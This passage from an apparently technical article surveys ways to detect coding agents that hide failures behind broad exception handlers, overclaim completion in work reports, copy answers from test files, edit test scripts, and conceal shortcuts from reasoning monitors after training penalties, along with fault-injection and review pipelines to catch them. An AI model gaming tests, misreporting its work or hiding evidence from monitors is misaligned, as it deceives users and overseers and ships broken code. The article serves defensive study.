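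For bugs that developers have already fixed, a reviewer can compare the agent's patch with theirs. If the developers corrected a table name and the agent added an exception handler, that is strong evidence of concealment. A difference alone is weak evidence, because programmers can fix most bugs in several ways. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites a study of three repair systems in which 29.6% of the patches that passed the benchmark behaved differently from the developers' fix. Running all the available tests showed that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. Some of the remaining differences may be errors that no test covers, but many are probably harmless. The comparison is of little use in daily work, where the agent is writing the first fix.

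### Checking the agent's claims against its logs

An agent's log can contain evidence that the patch lacks. For the misspelled table, the log might show a traceback containing "prodcuts", an edit that adds a handler, one passing test and the closing message "Fixed the checkout crash". No step is suspicious by itself, but together they show that the agent claimed more than it had established.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one case, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, then announced that the tables would now exist. The same errors came back. The routine was silently discarding every piece of SQL it received,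 because each piece began with a comment.

They also built a detector, FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a report with the log. For unfaithful claims, it had a precision of 91% and a recall of 87%, compared with 79% and 60% when the same model was simply asked to find such claims. Part of the difference between these figures and FrogNano's 5.7% is again due to the base rate. The published error rates imply that about a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful. If only 5% had been, FaithDetector's precision would have been about 67%.

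Some log checks can also be automated. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, describes cases where an agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. A program can find such cases by comparing the submitted files with the versions that the tests ran on. The benchmark's results suggest checking claims of complete work first. In all nine final reports that the record did not support, the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure contradicted the record.

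Failing tests need the same scrutiny. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents extend a program in stages, 367 stages ended with tests still failing. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or existed before it. Some of those explanations may be correct, and running the same tests on the earlier code would confirm or refute many of them.

However, an agent can report a change accurately and still write code that hides a failure. If it writes "the lookup now returns 0 if the query fails," the description is correct, but the checkout will still charge nothing when the query fails. A reviewer who reads that description can reject the handler at once, but an omission is harder to catch. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review and found that 59–96% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the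 model. Some of the misleading reviews claimed to be complete, while others did not mention that they were incomplete.

### Tests the agent has not seen

Hidden tests are the usual defence against code written to pass visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how well this defence works. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, with test files the agents could read and edit. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and a person then read it.

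There were 14 such alarms. Seven were reward hacks, such as answers copied from the test file. Three were heuristics, which worked on many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Precision was therefore 50%, or 71% if heuristics count as hacks. That is far higher than the precision of FrogNano's rules, but the sample is very small.

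Hidden tests also missed some cases. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test because the problem's tests were badly distributed. Gabor and colleagues describe one kind of heuristic that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed answer for large ones, such as 0 where 0 is usually right. This fixed answer is much like a fallback value. If the visible and hidden tests come from the same pool, and no test in that pool makes the fixed answer wrong, hiding some of them can't expose the heuristic. Hidden tests also can't expose a swallowed exception if no test makes the connection fail.

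Tests seldom execute the error handling in agents' code. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran the test suites of projects that had merged agents' changes and recorded which added lines the tests executed. The tests missed 81.0% of the 1,356 Python lines that they classed as try/catch error handling, and 86.0% of the 43 such lines in Java.

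In Python, the tests also missed most other code, including 73.6% of function calls, so they missed handlers only somewhat more often. In Java, they missed just 16.1% of assignments, so the gap for error handling is much more striking, but 43 lines is a small sample. Dipongkor and colleagues labelled each line by its innermost construct, so a "return 0" inside a handler probably counts as a return statement and not as error handling. The tests missed 71.4% of return statements in Python. The study also doesn't compare these results with people's pull requests, and earlier work suggests that people neglect exceptions in their tests too.

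A passing test suite is weak evidence that an agent's handlers report failures. A test that asserts only that the result is a number may execute a line without checking that it behaves correctly. About half of the pull requests that changed product code also included no test changes.

Asking the agent to monitor its own program may not be enough to catch failures. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) had agents write programs together with checks meant to detect when the programs stopped working. In four of five domains, the checks missed at least half of the failures. Where a program had access to its own outcome, a one-line rule about that outcome did better than the agents' checks.

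### Language models as reviewers

Gabor and colleagues also asked language models to classify each solution, given the problem, as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On problems with fair tests, GPT-5 caught every known hack and raised one false alarm, and two other models made no mistakes. There were only 12 known hacks, too few to rank the models reliably. The researchers read only solutions that at least one method had flagged and a few others, so they could have overlooked hacks that every method missed.

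An agent's patch is harder to judge than a contest solution, which is one short file with a precise specification. The patch may depend on dozens of files, and whether 0 is an acceptable answer may depend on a caller in another folder. Gabor and colleagues note that in another benchmark, model judges did substantially worse on real repositories than on contest problems. They also cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which a model judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of hacks. If 5% of runs were hacks, 49% of the runs flagged at those error rates would be hacks. That is precise enough to help a reviewer, but not to reject patches automatically.

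These judges were looking for reward hacks in general. The main evidence on swallowed exceptions is Parris's comparison, in which a model passed most of the checks that the AIRA scanner had marked as failed. Nobody established which was right, but running the code can settle such disagreements.

### Forcing the guarded call to fail

Fault injection means making an operation fail on purpose and observing what the rest of the program does. It applies the definition of concealment almost directly, because it shows what the caller receives after a failure. For the price lookup, a tester can replace the database cursor with a stand-in that always raises a chosen exception:

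```python
class BrokenCursor:
    def __init__(self, error):
        self.error = error

    def execute(self, *args):
        raise self.error

def outcome(lookup, error):
    try:
        value = lookup(BrokenCursor(error), 7)
    except Exception as raised:
        return "raised " + type(raised).__name__
    return "returned " + repr(value)
```

The broad handler in "outcome" is a legitimate one, since its whole purpose is to record what came out. The tester calls "outcome" once with an OperationalError, for a lost connection, and once with a ProgrammingError, for the misspelled table. A second stand-in runs the query normally but finds no row, as if the shop had never stocked item 7. The five versions of get_price respond as follows:

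| Version | Lost connection | Misspelled table | No such item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handler | Raised OperationalError | Raised ProgrammingError | Raised TypeError |
| Narrow handler, re-raises | Raised PriceUnavailable | Raised ProgrammingError | Raised TypeError |
| Empty handler | Returned None | Returned None | Returned None |
| Broad handler, returns 0 | Returned 0 | Returned 0 | Returned 0 |
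| Broad handler, logs and returns 0 | Returned 0 | Returned 0 | Returned 0 |

0 and None can both be genuine results, so the last three versions conceal all three failures. The TypeError in the first two rows is a clumsy way to report a missing item, but the caller can't mistake it for a price.

This method doesn't depend on how the code hides the failure. Syntax rules and exception-flow analysis both overlook a dictionary lookup with a default. A tester can expose it by having the stand-in price service send an error message with no price, as the real service would after the access key expired, and seeing that the function returns 0.

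Once the tester has decided what the caller should receive, the check can become a permanent test:

```python
def test_lost_connection():
    with pytest.raises(PriceUnavailable):
        get_price(BrokenCursor(OperationalError()), 7)
```

*Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) calls this an exceptional-behaviour test. It proposes giving a language model such tests to specify the error handling it should add to existing code. An agent would then start with the requirement that the lookup report a lost connection.

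### Fault injection on a large scale

Forcing failures is practical for thousands of programs. *Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) tested 9,100 solutions that ten language models wrote for 24 ordinary back-end tasks, such as refunding an order or sending queued emails. The test harness interrupted each solution just before a database, file or email operation, either by raising the error that the operation would raise or by killing the process. It then reran the solution, as an operator would, and inspected the data. The harness ran 202,401 scenarios, about 22 for each solution.

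Their main finding is that a crash test can make code look safe when the protection comes from the database library. Consider a refund that credits the customer and then marks the order as refunded, with a crash between the two steps. By default, Python's library for the SQLite database automatically groups these changes into a transaction, so the crash cancels the credit and running the code again refunds the customer only once. In "autocommit" mode, the database saves each change immediately, so the second run credits the customer a second time. Of the database code that never left data half-updated in the default mode, 54% left it half-updated in autocommit mode.

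The same can happen with the price lookup. If the shop's database driver reconnects automatically, a tester who cuts the real connection may still see a correct price and conclude that the handler is sound. Repeating the test with reconnection turned off would show what the handler does.

Mahmud and colleagues checked the state of the data, not what callers received, so their results do not show how often models swallow exceptions. Raising an error instead of killing the process changed the verdict for only five solutions. In these tasks, the order and grouping of the changes mattered more than the exception handlers did.

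The study also offers practical guidance for testing. Some solutions built "unique" keys from the clock, so a repeat run looked safe within the same second and unsafe a second later. The researchers had to simulate the time and give each scenario its own temporary folder. Before every round of tests, they checked that the harness correctly classified 58 reference solutions, most of them deliberately flawed. Someone testing exception handlers could run the same check with versions of get_price whose behaviour is already known.

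A forced failure is informative only if the program reaches it. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which injects faults into the cloud platform OpenStack, checks whether the workload runs the changed code and whether doing so has an observable effect. If no test scenario looks up a price, breaking the price query will change nothing, and the result could be mistaken for good error handling. According to the paper, a fixed rule for injecting faults is precise and repeatable but doesn't account for each call's role in the program.

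Fault injection shows how the patched code responds when the call to save an order or the telemetry call fails, but a person or a specification must define the right response to each failure.

### A pipeline in order of cost

No single check is both cheap and reliable, so it makes sense to run the cheap ones on everything and let them decide where the expensive ones go first. One possible order is:

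| Stage | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the handlers and fallback values that the patch adds | The code before and after | Early returns and other patterns without a rule; what each operation guarantees |
| 2. Match them with the reported traceback, the agent's log and its closing claims | A bug report and a full log | Handlers in new features; harmful handlers that the agent describes honestly |
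| 3. Have a language model read the patch, its callers and any reference fix | A model call for each patch | Callers outside the text it reads; cases it judges too leniently |
| 4. Remove the handler and repeat the reported steps; run hidden tests | A working copy of the program | Any failure that neither the steps nor the tests create |
| 5. Force the guarded calls to fail | Stand-ins for outside services, and a decision about the right response | Calls that no scenario reaches; faults that nobody thought to imitate |
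| 6. Have a person decide the remaining cases | An expert's time | Whatever the earlier stages ranked too low |

The early stages should rank handlers rather than discard them. In the invented example, the group that triggers the first rule but lacks the position signal contains 18 handlers that conceal a failure and about 230 harmless ones, so about 7% of the group conceal a failure. Deleting this group from the queue would lose more than a third of the real cases, while reviewing it second would only take more time.

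The first rule misses another five concealing handlers, which are among the more than 700 it doesn't flag. A team can learn how many it misses only by testing some unflagged handlers too. A random sample of 200 would contain between one and two concealing handlers on average, so the team would need a large sample, or results pooled over many patches, to estimate the pipeline's recall with any confidence.

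Some code should undergo fault injection on every change, whatever the earlier stages find. For example, an empty handler around the operation that saves an order can do enough damage to justify the testing. For telemetry, stage 1 may be the only stage worth running.

### What evidence of intent would add

None of these stages establishes why the agent wrote the handler. A reviewer can reject the patch without knowing the reason, but the reason matters for preventing similar patches. An agent that doesn't know which exceptions a function can raise may need better documentation. If an agent understands the fault and hides it to finish the task, documentation won't help, and its developers have reason to doubt its other work.

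The most useful evidence is the order of events in the log. If the agent reads the traceback, writes in its reasoning that the table name is wrong, adds an exception handler anyway and then reports the bug as fixed, ignorance is a poor explanation. An honest mistake is much more likely if the agent never saw the table name in the error.

Actions that could not have raised the score can also be evidence of intent. FrogNano's rubric counts weakening a graded test as a sign of intent, even though the harness restores the test before grading. Such actions can still have innocent explanations. In *EvilGenie*, Google's Gemini deleted test files in several runs, but only after its correct solutions had passed, apparently to tidy up. In another run it edited the test script, citing a problem with the script's input and output in its reasoning. Gabor and colleagues counted this as reward hacking because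 the edit also removed a time limit, even though the submitted solution was correct.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, so an experiment can test an explanation more directly. Researchers could give an agent the misspelled-table bug many times, tell it in half of the runs that the graders will cut the database connection, and count the handlers that return 0. If such handlers nearly disappeared from the runs with the warning, that would show the agent could avoid them, and lack of skill would not explain the ones in the other runs. An equal number in both halves would suggest habit or a poor grasp of the code. Even a clear difference would leave some doubt, because the agent also learns from the warning what the user wants.

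### Training against the detector

Developers with a working detector will be tempted to use it as a penalty in reinforcement learning. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports an encouraging example. The team monitored each training run for shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online, and penalised the runs that matched. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests using a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

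Both results depend on the monitor, so any shortcut it missed would count as a clean pass. The team expected new shortcuts to appear. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looked for them in the latest runs, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor. They argue that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves.

A penalty can also teach a model to hide the evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A penalty on closing claims or log entries could have a similar effect, which would make both the second stage of the pipeline and any evidence of intent unreliable.

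The stages differ in how easily a model could evade them. It can avoid a penalty on broad handlers just by writing a lookup with a default, but to avoid a penalty based on fault injection it has to change what the caller receives, which is much closer to what developers want. It could still learn to recognise the stand-ins, or to report only the kinds of failure included in training. A team can check for this by keeping some faults out of the reward. For example, it might train with lost connections and missing tables, and save expired keys and malformed replies for evaluation. If the model reported the first two and returned 0 for the others, training would have taught it to report those particular faults without removing its habit of hiding failures.
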